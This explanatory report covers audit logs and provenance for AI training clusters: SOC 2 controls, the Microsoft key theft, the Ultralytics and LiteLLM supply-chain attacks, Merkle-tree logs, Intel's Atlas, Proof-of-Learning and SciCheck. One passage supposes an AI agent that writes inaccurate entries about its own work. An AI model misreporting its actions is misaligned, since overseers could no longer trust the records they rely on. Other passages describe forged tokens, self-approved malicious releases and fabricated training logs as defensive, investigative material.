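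Most companies under CC6 keep some access records, because a Type II auditor needs evidence that controls operated. Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details*, a vendor's guide, warns that auditors treat anything undocumented as if it had never happened. But this evidence can be much less detailed than an audit log. A signed request form and a list of current accounts may satisfy the auditor for CC6.2, but neither shows what anyone did on the cluster. CC6 also sets no retention period, so a company could export samples for the auditor and then let the underlying log expire.

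A developer that wants an auditor to test its logs can make logging one of its own controls, such as by stating that the cluster logs every login, failure and permission change and that the developer keeps the entries for two years. The auditor can then check whether it did. For the content of each entry, the developer could borrow from AU-3 in the federal catalogue SP 800-53, which lists what an entry must establish. The catalogue overlaps only loosely with AICPA's SOC 2 criteria. AICPA's own comparison links criteria and controls in 385 pairs, but Open Security Architecture kept only 135 of them after having AI models rate the texts.

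### Monitoring, response and changes

CC7 requires a company to monitor its systems, and CC7.1 and CC7.2 apply before anyone has identified an incident. The points of focus for CC7.1 suggest software that alerts staff to unauthorized changes to important files. Such software usually compares hashes, so it would suit approved weights better than weights still in training, which keep changing. CC7.2 requires monitoring for anomalies and analyzing whether they are security events. Its points of focus mention stolen credentials and "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel". In both cases, a successful login is weak evidence that the activity was legitimate.

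Under CC7.3, the company evaluates a security event to decide whether it is an incident. Under CC7.4, it follows a defined program to understand, contain and repair the damage and to inform those affected. A point of focus under CC7.5, on recovery, recommends finding the root cause. A company would struggle to do any of this without logs, so Openlane puts continuous monitoring of audit logs under CC7, although no AICPA point of focus uses those words.

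CC8.1 requires the company to authorize, document, test, approve and implement changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Including data is helpful for AI because a new version of a training dataset can change a model as much as new code can. Openlane recommends keeping a database of all changes and who authorized, tested and implemented each one, which resembles the approval entries in the Brown scheme. CC8.1 addresses lapses like the 2025 changes to Grok's system prompt at xAI, which skipped review.

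An investigator usually needs records under all three groups. Suppose a training job loads an unexpected checkpoint at 2:10 a.m. The CC6 login records may show which account submitted the job. CC7 monitoring may show that the account connected from an unfamiliar address, and CC8 change records may show that nobody had approved a different checkpoint. If the systems use different names for the same person, or their clocks are out of sync, the investigator may not be able to match these entries.

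### The records on a training cluster

AICPA doesn't prescribe specific evidence, so the third column below gives examples of what an auditor could reasonably request.

| Record | Criterion it supports | Evidence an auditor samples | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and failed attempts | CC6.1; CC7.2 for unusual patterns | Login settings; a selection of sessions matched to current staff; alerts and the follow-up to them | Shows which accounts were active before a suspicious job, and whether someone had been guessing passwords |
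| Second factors | CC6.6 for access from outside | The rule that demands a second factor; remote sessions with the result of the check | Shows whether a stolen password would have been enough, and which phone or hardware key approved the login |
| Credentials issued and revoked | CC6.2 | Access requests with the owner's approval; leavers' last days compared with revocation times | Shows whether a former employee's key still worked on the night in question |
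| Privilege changes | CC6.3 | Permission changes with approvals; periodic access reviews | Shows who could overwrite a checkpoint at that time, and who had given them that power |
| Service-account tokens | CC6.1 and CC6.2 | An inventory with each token's owner, purpose and expiry date; records of replacement | Narrows down which programs held the token and which people could have copied it |
| Emergency access | CC6.3; CC8.1 for emergency changes | Each use, with its reason, approver, duration and later review | Shows whether someone used an emergency account to avoid the normal approval |

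Emergency access is the use of an account with broad permissions when normal access fails, for instance when the identity provider is down during a training run. It should be rare, so the auditor may be able to examine every instance. The investigator should do the same, since someone could claim an emergency to excuse unusual access.

Service-account tokens are harder to trace to a person. In the bank example from the previous section, entry 3 recorded that a training service account had started the fine-tuning run for engineer A. To verify this, an investigator would want three more records: A's own login with its second factor, the token that the cluster issued to A's session, and the job that presented that token. If ten engineers use one long-lived token, the records identify the service account but not the engineer who used it. Secure Controls Framework's *What does SOC 2 CC6 require?*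 lists shared credentials, an issue at OpenAI in 2026, among the common failings under CC6, along with late access reviews and former employees who keep their access.

An auditor testing CC6.2 only needs to see that the right person approved an account, but an investigator needs the account's identifier, the address it connected from, the exact time and every later action. Before relying on a developer's CC6 evidence, an investigator should therefore ask for the original log entries, not only the spreadsheets and screenshots that staff prepared for the audit.

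### How much a sample can miss

Auditors rarely examine every login. They test a sample, and their findings mostly concern whether staff followed routine procedures. In Openlane's example, an auditor requests ten signed access forms and finds that the chief information officer signed only nine, which counts as a deficiency. Openlane adds that CC6 produces more deficiencies than any other group of criteria, especially in tests of whether controls operated.

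Such a sample is poor at finding a rare intruder. If a share *p* of all sessions is illicit and an auditor draws *n* sessions at random from a large log, the chance of including at least one illicit session is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one session in 1,000 is illicit, the chance that a random sample of 25 includes at least one illicit session is 1 − 0.999<sup>25</sup>, or about 2.5%. The chance rises quickly when illicit sessions are more common.

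| Illicit share of sessions | Chance that a sample of 25 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% |

The auditor would need a sample of 693 sessions for an even chance of including a one-in-1,000 session, and almost 3,000 for a 95% chance. If 11% of sessions broke a rule, a sample of 25 would still contain no violations about 5% of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread carelessness but very weak evidence that nobody broke in.

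The real chance of detection is lower still, because the auditor also has to recognize the illicit session. A session that began with a stolen password and an approved second factor looks like any other. Software can check every session against a list of rules, for instance by searching a year of logins for accounts that belonged to former employees. This removes the sampling problem but won't catch an intruder who satisfies the rules.

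A SOC 2 auditor judges whether controls work in general, so these limits aren't a defect in SOC 2. But they mean that a developer accused of releasing a sabotaged model can't use a clean Type II report as proof that nobody tampered with the weights.

### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders read email at 22 organizations and in more than 500 personal accounts, and for much of that time the systems accepted them as legitimate users. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US board of officials and industry experts, published the most detailed public account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft calls the intruders' group Storm-0558, and the Board, citing several sources, connects it to the Chinese government. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

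Storm-0558 used forged tokens to get into other people's accounts. After a successful login, the identity provider issues a token, a short digital pass that other systems accept in place of another login. The provider signs the token with a secret key so that those systems can check where it came from. Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, so it could make its own tokens for those accounts without needing a password or second factor.

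Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. A flaw in the software that checked tokens also let this consumer key open business and government mailboxes. An auditor sampling logins would probably have noticed nothing, but might have found the problem by asking for the age of every active signing key. The point of focus on protecting keys under CC6.1 gives auditors a reason to request that information.

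The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log that most victims didn't have. It paid for a premium license that included MailItemsAccessed, a record of access to mailboxes. Its security team had used this record to build rules that compared each application's current activity with its norm. One rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised alerts on June 16, 2023. The alerts could have reflected normal use, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The authentication records showed what looked like a valid user, so in SOC 2 terms the control that detected the intrusion belonged under CC7.2.

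Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over devices. It took ten days to realize that its identity system had never issued the tokens. After Microsoft revoked the signing key, its own systems stopped using it, so any further attempt to use it had to be malicious. Investigators could therefore search for the key's signature and identify the targeted accounts with high confidence.

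The history of the theft was much harder to recover. Microsoft dated the start of the email intrusion to May 15, about a month before the discovery, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because the standard retention period for the logs was 30 days. The group set up its first known server for the operation only around May 15, which supports Microsoft's date, but the expired logs could have shown whether there was earlier activity.

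Other evidence had never existed because some victims had no license for Microsoft's premium log. Microsoft turned the log on for them after the discovery, but it captured only new activity, so the Commerce Department couldn't see what the intruders had read earlier. Microsoft first told the department that the intruders had taken data on June 21, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from June 6. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify Microsoft's claims about earlier activity because the British victims lacked the premium log too. On Microsoft's initial advice, the centre spent two days collecting phones and other devices, based on a theory that turned out to be wrong. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later concluded from a partial reconstruction that the intruders couldn't have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed data, so customers with the premium log could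 have detected them.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft's staff drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company said the group had probably found the key in a crash dump (a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure) during a break-in in 2021. Microsoft had no log showing the key in a crash dump or leaving the network in one. It told the Board in November that the published account was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024. The 2021 break-in remains a plausible source because the group used an engineer's account to get into Microsoft's network and look for information about identity systems, but no direct evidence connects the break-in to the key.

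A similar theft could undermine the records of a training cluster. Kubernetes, for example, uses signed tokens to authenticate service accounts. Someone with the signing key could submit a job as the training service account, and the log would attribute the job to that account. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the key in hardware that won't export it and by replacing the key regularly. The developer can also give each token a unique number and log it both when the identity provider issues the token and when the cluster accepts it. If a token appears only in the log of accepted tokens, either it was forged or the log of issued tokens is incomplete. The developer has to keep both logs for at least nine months for this comparison to help after that long.

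The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of audit logging by default and at no extra charge. This would help developers that rent their clusters, since they can't recreate log entries the provider never collected.

### Guidance for AI and the auditors due by December 31

The SOC 2 criteria contain nothing specific to AI models. In July 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a more specialized list, the AI Controls Matrix, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It builds on the association's older matrix for cloud services, adds a domain on model security, and marks which controls address threats such as data poisoning and model manipulation. Its logging and monitoring domain has objectives for protecting and retaining audit logs, which CC6 lacks.

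The matrix also assigns responsibility for each control among companies such as the cloud provider, the model's developer and the business that builds an application on the model. This helps when a developer rents its cluster and each side assumes the other keeps the login records. Accountants can already test a company against the Alliance's cloud matrix as part of a SOC 2 examination, and AI controls could be added to the criteria in the same way. Without such an examination, outsiders have only the developer's word that it follows the matrix.

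Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, under an accord they signed with the White House in September. The deadlines came out of a December 3 meeting, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of December, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

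The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no binding deadline. The published commitments also set no criteria for the audit and don't mention access to development logs. An auditor hired to "monitor model safety" might test finished models, inspect security controls, or both. A SOC 2 report gives readers more information because it identifies the criteria and the system. A Type II report also identifies the period covered and the tests performed.

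According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies' planned controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". To check this, an auditor would need authentication records showing which systems each AI agent logged in to, with whose credentials and with what permission.

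## Signed logs in the Ultralytics compromise and Intel's Atlas

An investigator who relies on a developer's log has to assume that nobody edited it. System administrators can often edit the logs of the machines they run, and so can an intruder who takes over an administrator's account. Anyone who properly checks a tamper-evident log will notice such edits, though the log doesn't prevent them. In December 2024, a public log of this kind helped investigators work out how someone had published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular machine-learning library. Researchers at Intel have since proposed similar logs for model training.

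### Hash chains

The Brown University scheme uses the simplest design, a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone edits entry 3 of the bank's seven entries, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 4. To hide the edit, they have to correct the copy in entry 4, which changes entry 4's own hash, so they have to correct entry 5 too, and so on to the end of the log.

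A computer can recompute a million hashes in seconds, so a chain gives little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole file. It also doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted the latest entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Giving the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, addresses both problems. If anyone later changes or removes an entry, the log will no longer produce the hash the outsider holds.

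An outsider who holds only the latest hash in a hash chain and wants to confirm one entry needs at least one hash for every later entry. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, confirming the oldest would take 1,048,575 hashes, or about 34 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

### Merkle trees

This check requires far less computation with a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. A program hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the resulting hashes until only one remains. This last hash, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

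Suppose the bank adds an eighth entry in April, when it withdraws its mortgage assistant. It now wants to show a regulator that the log contains entry 6, the risk officer's approval, without revealing the other entries. The regulator already holds the root. The bank sends entry 6 and three hashes: h<sub>5</sub> (the hash of entry 5), h<sub>7–8</sub> (the combined hash of entries 7 and 8) and h<sub>1–4</sub> (the combined hash of the first four). Writing H for the hash function, the regulator computes:

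1. h<sub>6</sub> = H(entry 6)
2. h<sub>5–6</sub> = H(h<sub>5</sub>, h<sub>6</sub>)
3. h<sub>5–8</sub> = H(h<sub>5–6</sub>, h<sub>7–8</sub>)
4. root = H(h<sub>1–4</sub>, h<sub>5–8</sub>)

If the result equals the regulator's root, entry 6 is in the log exactly as the bank sent it. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. Eight entries need three hashes because 8 is 2<sup>3</sup>, and each doubling of the log adds one hash. A log of 1,048,576 entries, or 2<sup>20</sup>, needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

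A consistency proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of the new one. Suppose the regulator kept h<sub>1–4</sub>, the root from March 6, when the log had four entries. After the eighth entry, the bank sends h<sub>5–8</sub>, and the regulator combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If someone had altered entry 2 since March 6, they wouldn't match. If the old log ends at a less convenient point, the proof needs a few more hashes, but for a log of 1,048,576 entries it never needs more than 21.

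### Signed tree heads and write-once storage

The operator of a log regularly publishes a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The operator signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the operator can't plausibly deny having signed it.

A dishonest operator could build a new tree and sign that too. Outsiders can detect this by keeping the old heads and asking for consistency proofs. They should also compare heads with each other, because an operator could show one tree to the regulator and another to customers. Even someone who steals the signing key can't make a rewritten log consistent with heads that outsiders already hold.

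Saved heads can also reveal backdated entries. If a manager adds an approval in April and dates it March 9, the heads that outsiders received in March won't cover it. A head can't show exactly when an event happened, but it shows that the entries it covers existed by the time the outsider received it.

Entries newer than the last published head remain unprotected. If the operator publishes a head every hour, an intruder who controls the log can drop up to an hour of entries without contradicting any published head. Publishing heads more often shortens the unprotected period.

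Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted before a set date, and in the strictest settings even the administrator can't override it. A Merkle tree can reveal that the risk officer's approval is missing but can't restore it, so a developer has reason to use both. But write-once storage also preserves mistakes. If a program accidentally logs a customer's medical details, nobody can remove them before the set date, which is another reason to log a hash and keep the text elsewhere.

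### Two ways of publishing Ultralytics

Developers use Ultralytics to train and run image-recognition models. They usually download it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry of Python software. Four malicious versions appeared there between December 4 and 7, 2024.

A project can publish on PyPI with an API token, a long-lived secret that works for whoever holds it. It can also use Trusted Publishing, where the project names a build system in advance and PyPI gives that system a short-lived token to publish with. Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing with GitHub Actions, a service that builds software from code stored on GitHub. Its releases also came with attestations, signed statements of which repository and build procedure had published each file. Sigstore, a public signing service, recorded the signatures in a transparency log, a tamper-evident log that anyone can search.

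But an old API token for the project still worked. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how the signed records distinguished the two routes. The dates come from the security company Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

| Malicious versions | Published | Signed build record | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | December 4 and 5 | Present | The project's own build system published them |
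| 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | December 7 | None, and no matching activity in the source repository | Someone uploaded them directly with a token |

For the first two versions, this ruled out a stolen token, so the malicious code either was in the source repository or had entered during the build. Investigators later traced it to a cache of files that the build system reused from earlier runs. The last two versions had no attestation, which was evidence only because the project's normal releases had one.

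Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had apparently "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", according to the security company Socket. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build the attestation system, replied that the malicious packages had valid attestations. Woodruff's point is more useful to investigators. The attestations on the first two versions correctly recorded that the project's build system had published them, but did not show whether the contents were safe.

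The attestations also identified a build procedure, not a person, and PyPI's analysis doesn't name a culprit. Installation tools at the time didn't check attestations, so they triggered no alert, and version 8.3.41 stayed available for about 12 hours. PyPI expected such attacks to become less effective once tools recorded where a project's releases normally come from. Such a tool could have rejected the two versions from December 7 but would have accepted the earlier two.

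### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM, an open-source program that lets developers use many companies' language models, had no such records when it was attacked on March 24, 2026. Someone published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the project adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack. Genuine versions therefore also lacked publishing attestations, so a missing attestation couldn't identify the malicious ones.

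LiteLLM's maintainers had to compare files instead. Their *Security Update* (2026) says early evidence suggested that the attacker bypassed the build system and uploaded directly to PyPI, perhaps through a maintainer's account. To check earlier releases, the maintainers downloaded the published files, computed their hashes, searched them for known traces of the malware, and compared their contents with the corresponding source code. They then listed 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images as clean, with their hashes, so users could check their own copies.

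A model developer couldn't do the same with weights, which have no readable source code. The nearest equivalent is a record of the data, code and settings that produced them.

LiteLLM's maintainers told users to find out whether they had installed either version by checking the installed version number, searching the logs of their build jobs, and looking for a file the malware left behind and for connections to two internet domains. CircleCI, which runs build jobs for other companies, also advised users in its *Reminder* to search cloud audit logs such as AWS's CloudTrail for unexpected use of their credentials. A clean version number was weak evidence that a machine had never installed either version, because the machine could have updated since March 24.

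Build logs were better evidence if a company still had them. LiteLLM published two user-written scripts that search the logs for the malicious version numbers. Both scripts skip any job whose log is missing or inaccessible. A company whose logs had expired could therefore run one, read "No matches found" and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

LiteLLM and PyPI also disagree about how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, whereas PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would have been only about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes, even if every one had fetched a malicious version, so the longer figure is more plausible.

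If the upload was at 10:39 and PyPI's figure is right, the packages remained available until about 13:11. By default, the scripts searched only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44, so they would have missed any that started in the last 27 minutes. LiteLLM's written advice used a safer limit of 16:00. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the maintainers and PyPI had deleted the packages by then.

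Users of LiteLLM's official container image could rule out exposure without searching any logs, because the image specified fixed versions of its components and never fetched the malicious ones. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. It recommends that developers instead use a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. An investigator who has a build's lock file can tell which packages that build should have used.

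LiteLLM advised users to replace every password and key on any affected machine. The attack may have compromised more than 2,500 organizations, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*.

### A valid signature on a malicious release

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system and began signing its container images. LiteLLM said that on October 21, 2026, that system "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0. The March attacker had bypassed the build system, but this time an intruder controlled it, so the signature correctly showed that the release had come from that system.

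The approvals were no more reliable. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that an authorized engineer normally starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, approves it. A few days earlier, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The intruder, who had stolen several staff members' access tokens, started the release from one account and approved it from another, so the log appeared to show two colleagues agreeing to it.

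Wang thinks the intruder used separate accounts to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log. But the intruder had to use the organization owner's account to disable restrictions on a repository. Such changes should be rare, so a developer could have software alert several people whenever the log records one.

In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) compared the release's file hashes with those of the public source code, which revealed the tampering. The release didn't match the version it was supposed to come from, dated 06:59 UTC. Most of its files matched a later version, from 08:50, but five had been edited. Four of the edits also appeared in legitimate releases, and the fifth contained the line that added the malware to the installed package.

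LiteLLM noticed the release within about 80 minutes and had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23 UTC, an hour and 43 minutes after publication. In November it switched to keyless signing, where the build system gets a short-lived certificate for each signature instead of using a stored key. This makes it harder to steal a key and sign files elsewhere, but it would not have prevented the October release, because the intruder used the legitimate build system.

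### Signing models and recording their history

Developers can sign models much as they sign software. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a Model Signing project. The publisher signs the hashes of the model's files, and users can then check that the files they downloaded are the ones the publisher signed. Like a bare hash, the signature doesn't show how the publisher made the model.

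The C2PA standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, records more of a file's history. Photographers and news organizations were early users, partly because of concern about deepfakes. C2PA attaches a signed manifest to a picture, listing its origin and later edits. A manifest for a model could similarly connect a checkpoint to its dataset and training settings.

*Atlas*, by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs (2025), combines these ideas in a system for whole training pipelines. The paper considers a developer that rents computers from another company and downloads data or models from public sites. The system is meant to let outsiders detect tampering by the computer owner, the download site or the developer itself.

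### How Atlas works

Suppose the bank had used Atlas to fine-tune its mortgage assistant on rented machines. The process would have gone roughly like this:

1. A program called the attestation client hashes every file that enters the run, including the dataset and the base model. It checks the hashes against a list of known good values. This would supply the dataset hash that was missing from entry 3 of the bank's log.
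2. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor measures the firmware and software there and signs the result. The bank can then check that the expected software was running without taking the machine owner's word for it.
3. During the run, the client records the settings and changes to the weights. At the end, it hashes the new model and signs the whole record with a key generated inside the protected area.
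4. The record contains the hashes of the earlier records for the dataset and the base model. Someone who starts from the finished model can follow these hashes back through each stage.
5. The client sends the record to a transparency log built as a Merkle tree. Each pipeline can have its own tree, with the root of the previous pipeline's tree included in the next.

A verifier first checks the signatures and file hashes, then whether the software and operations were the expected ones, and finally the model's history as far back as the verifier's rules require.

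Weights in training have no fixed hash to compare with, so Atlas lets the verifier check the input files and software instead. If both were approved and the protected environment worked, an intruder would have had much less opportunity to alter the result.

The prototype works with Kubeflow, a tool for running machine-learning pipelines on Kubernetes, and stores its records in an extended version of Sigstore's log. Spoczynski and colleagues used the C2PA format for the records. Existing software had poor support for using C2PA with models, so they wrote their own library of about 2,300 lines of code.

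### The two case studies

In the first case study, Atlas covered BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, from the pretrained model through fine-tuning to deployment. The second used BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. Each training example contained a query, a relevant text and an irrelevant one. The researchers used Intel Xeon processors to fine-tune versions based on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B, which have about 2 billion parameters each.

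Training took less than 8% longer in all tests, and generating the manifests accounted for most of the added time. On a 30-day run, an 8% increase would add about two and a half days. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. Running checks in parallel and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and give only percentages, without running times or storage figures. Their security analysis is theoretical. They didn't have anyone try to tamper with a run to test whether Atlas would catch it, so the case studies mainly show that Atlas can run alongside existing tools with tolerable overhead.

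Atlas would be much harder to use for the largest models. Coordinating protected environments across many machines is still future work, and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model needed 512 nodes. Most of the computation for such models also runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators. Atlas protects the data passing between the main processor and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues say that support for attesting the accelerators themselves is still a problem. They add that traditional job schedulers often lack the monitoring Atlas needs, which could be an obstacle on supercomputers.

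### What Atlas takes on trust

Atlas assumes that the processor's protection has no known flaws and that the participants manage their keys well. It doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from measurements such as timing or power use. These exclusions matter to a developer that suspects its cloud provider, because the owner of a data center has physical access to the machines.

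Atlas also relies on the organization that runs the transparency log to keep correct hashes of the approved files. Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors or independent parties to do this. A vendor that runs the log for its own models would control evidence about tampering in which it may be a suspect. An independent operator would be better, especially if customers kept copies of the signed tree heads.

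The prototype has a similar weakness. For convenience, the researchers put the verification software in the same add-on as the attestation client, which runs alongside the training pipeline. In the design, the company operating that pipeline is one of the parties that might cheat, so a real deployment should run the verification elsewhere.

### False entries and missing ones

A Merkle tree can show that nobody altered an entry after it was logged, but not that the entry was true. The approval of LiteLLM's October release would have been misleading however well LiteLLM had stored it, because someone other than the account's owner was using the account. A training script could log the approved dataset's name but read a different file, and an AI agent that writes its own entries could describe its work inaccurately.

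Atlas reduces this risk because its client hashes the files instead of relying on a name that someone typed. It still can't detect poisoning that happened before the approval. To check some claims about a training run, an investigator can repeat part of the run and compare the results.

A Merkle tree can reveal a deleted entry but not an action that nobody logged. Like FG-Trac, Atlas would miss a run that bypassed its logging code, and every proof would still succeed. Investigators could identify the last two Ultralytics versions as direct uploads only because they could compare the files on PyPI with the attestations and the activity on GitHub.

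A developer can make similar comparisons on a training cluster. If the job scheduler shows that a team used 10,000 GPU-hours in March, but the runs in the team's audit log total only 9,400, someone should find out how the other 600 were used. The developer can also hash every checkpoint in storage and look for any missing from the log. These comparisons work best if different people control the two records, since an administrator who runs both the scheduler and the audit log could hide a job from both.

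## Checking a training record by re-running it, from Proof-of-Learning to SciCheck

A signed log can contain false entries, but an investigator can test an entry by repeating part of the training. Suppose the log holds checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 1,050, where a step is one update of the weights on one batch of data. The investigator loads the first checkpoint, trains for 50 steps using the batches, order and settings recorded in the log, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. If the developer used different data from what the log lists, the two shouldn't match.

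A developer who saves only a model's weights can restore the model but can't repeat the training that followed. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else a checkpoint has to contain. The optimizer, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes, keeps running averages of past gradients, which must be saved because they affect the next update. The checkpoint also needs the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the dataset, and the state of the random number generator.

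### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure. They wanted to help owners prove that a stolen model was theirs, and to help companies check training that they had sent to outside computers. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records the settings, the training examples used in each step and hashes of those examples. The checker then works through the log:

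1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test shows whether the weights still look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and pick the largest moves in each epoch. Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to show up there.
3. Repeat the *k* steps behind each of these moves.
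4. Accept the log if every result is close enough to the logged checkpoint.

A checker has to accept a close match rather than an exact one because honest runs differ slightly. Jia and colleagues measured the difference on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition model, using a scale where two independently trained models are 1 apart. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 200 epochs, with the same starting weights and data order, gave 0.955, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. A checker therefore has to re-run training in short segments. Saving one checkpoint per epoch, as many developers already did, kept the error well below 1.

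*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that false logs could pass the Proof-of-Learning check with less computation than honest training. The team, which included all seven of the method's inventors, traced part of the problem to the check's tolerance, which nobody knew how to set so that it allowed all the noise from honest training and nothing else.

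### SciCheck's statistical screen

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) combines re-running with a first test that takes less computation. It is meant for scientists who check each other's models. Before training, a scientist posts a blueprint to a tamper-evident ledger that specifies the dataset, model design, settings and procedure. A second scientist, the verifier, trains a reference model from the same blueprint on part of the data. Both record statistics at every step, such as the model's error and the size of the gradient.

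The screen compares the two sets of statistics. An anomaly detector, trained on the verifier's run, counts unusual steps in the submitted one. Another test looks for stretches that someone copied from an earlier epoch. The most useful test measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in direction, which Nguyen and colleagues call the effective signal:

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

Here ḡ is the mean of the gradient's entries and σ is their standard deviation. Flipping the signs of a share *s* of the entries multiplies the mean by about (1 − 2*s*) and leaves the denominator unchanged, so it multiplies η by about (1 − 2*s*)². Flipping 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the signal, and flipping 30% leaves 16%. SciCheck rejects a run whose average signal is below 40% of the verifier's.

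The scientist supplies these statistics, so a dishonest one could submit figures from a separate, honest run. SciCheck's second layer tests the computation itself.

### SciCheck's spot-check

1. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, they save the full training state at the start, the list of batches and the weights at the end.
2. After each epoch, they hash its checkpoints into a Merkle tree and post only the root to the ledger. A run of 25 epochs thus leaves 25 hashes there.
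3. Random numbers that didn't exist before the posting then decide which segments the verifier will check. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest.
4. The verifier uses the root to confirm that the files are the ones the scientist hashed, and repeats the 50 steps. The error is the distance between the two results, divided by how far the weights moved in the repeated segment.
5. If any error exceeds a tolerance, the verifier rejects the run. The verifier sets the tolerance beforehand by repeating segments of the reference run.

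If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks *k* of them, the run's chance of passing is at most about (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The same formula applies to an auditor's sample of logins. If the verifier checks ten segments, a run that is 10% fabricated has up to a 35% chance of passing, and one that is 30% fabricated has up to a 3% chance.

The main experiment used 1,620 runs of three kinds of small model, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One kind recognized signals in particle-physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. A quarter of the runs were honest. In the others, Nguyen and colleagues flipped gradient signs, corrupted training data, or skipped part of the training and made up the record. They tried each attack at strengths of 10%, 30% and 50%. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts, meaning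 honest runs that SciCheck rejected or tampered runs that it accepted.

| Type of run | Particle physics | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Gradient signs flipped, any strength | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Training data corrupted, any strength | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% fabricated | 37.8% | 46.7% | 31.1% |
| 30% fabricated | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| 50% fabricated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

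The spot-check accounted for nearly all of the system's ability to detect tampering. Used alone, it matched the full system on two kinds of model and did slightly better on the cat-and-dog runs. The effective-signal test missed every 10% sign flip on those same two kinds of model. No statistical detector distinguished fabricated runs from honest ones much better than chance, because the forger had copied genuine statistics. Most of the spot-check's misses occurred because it happened not to draw a fabricated segment. This was true of 21 of the 22 cat-and-dog runs that passed its ten draws with 10% of their segments fabricated. Checking 29 segments instead of ten would bring the theoretical chance of such a run passing below 5%.

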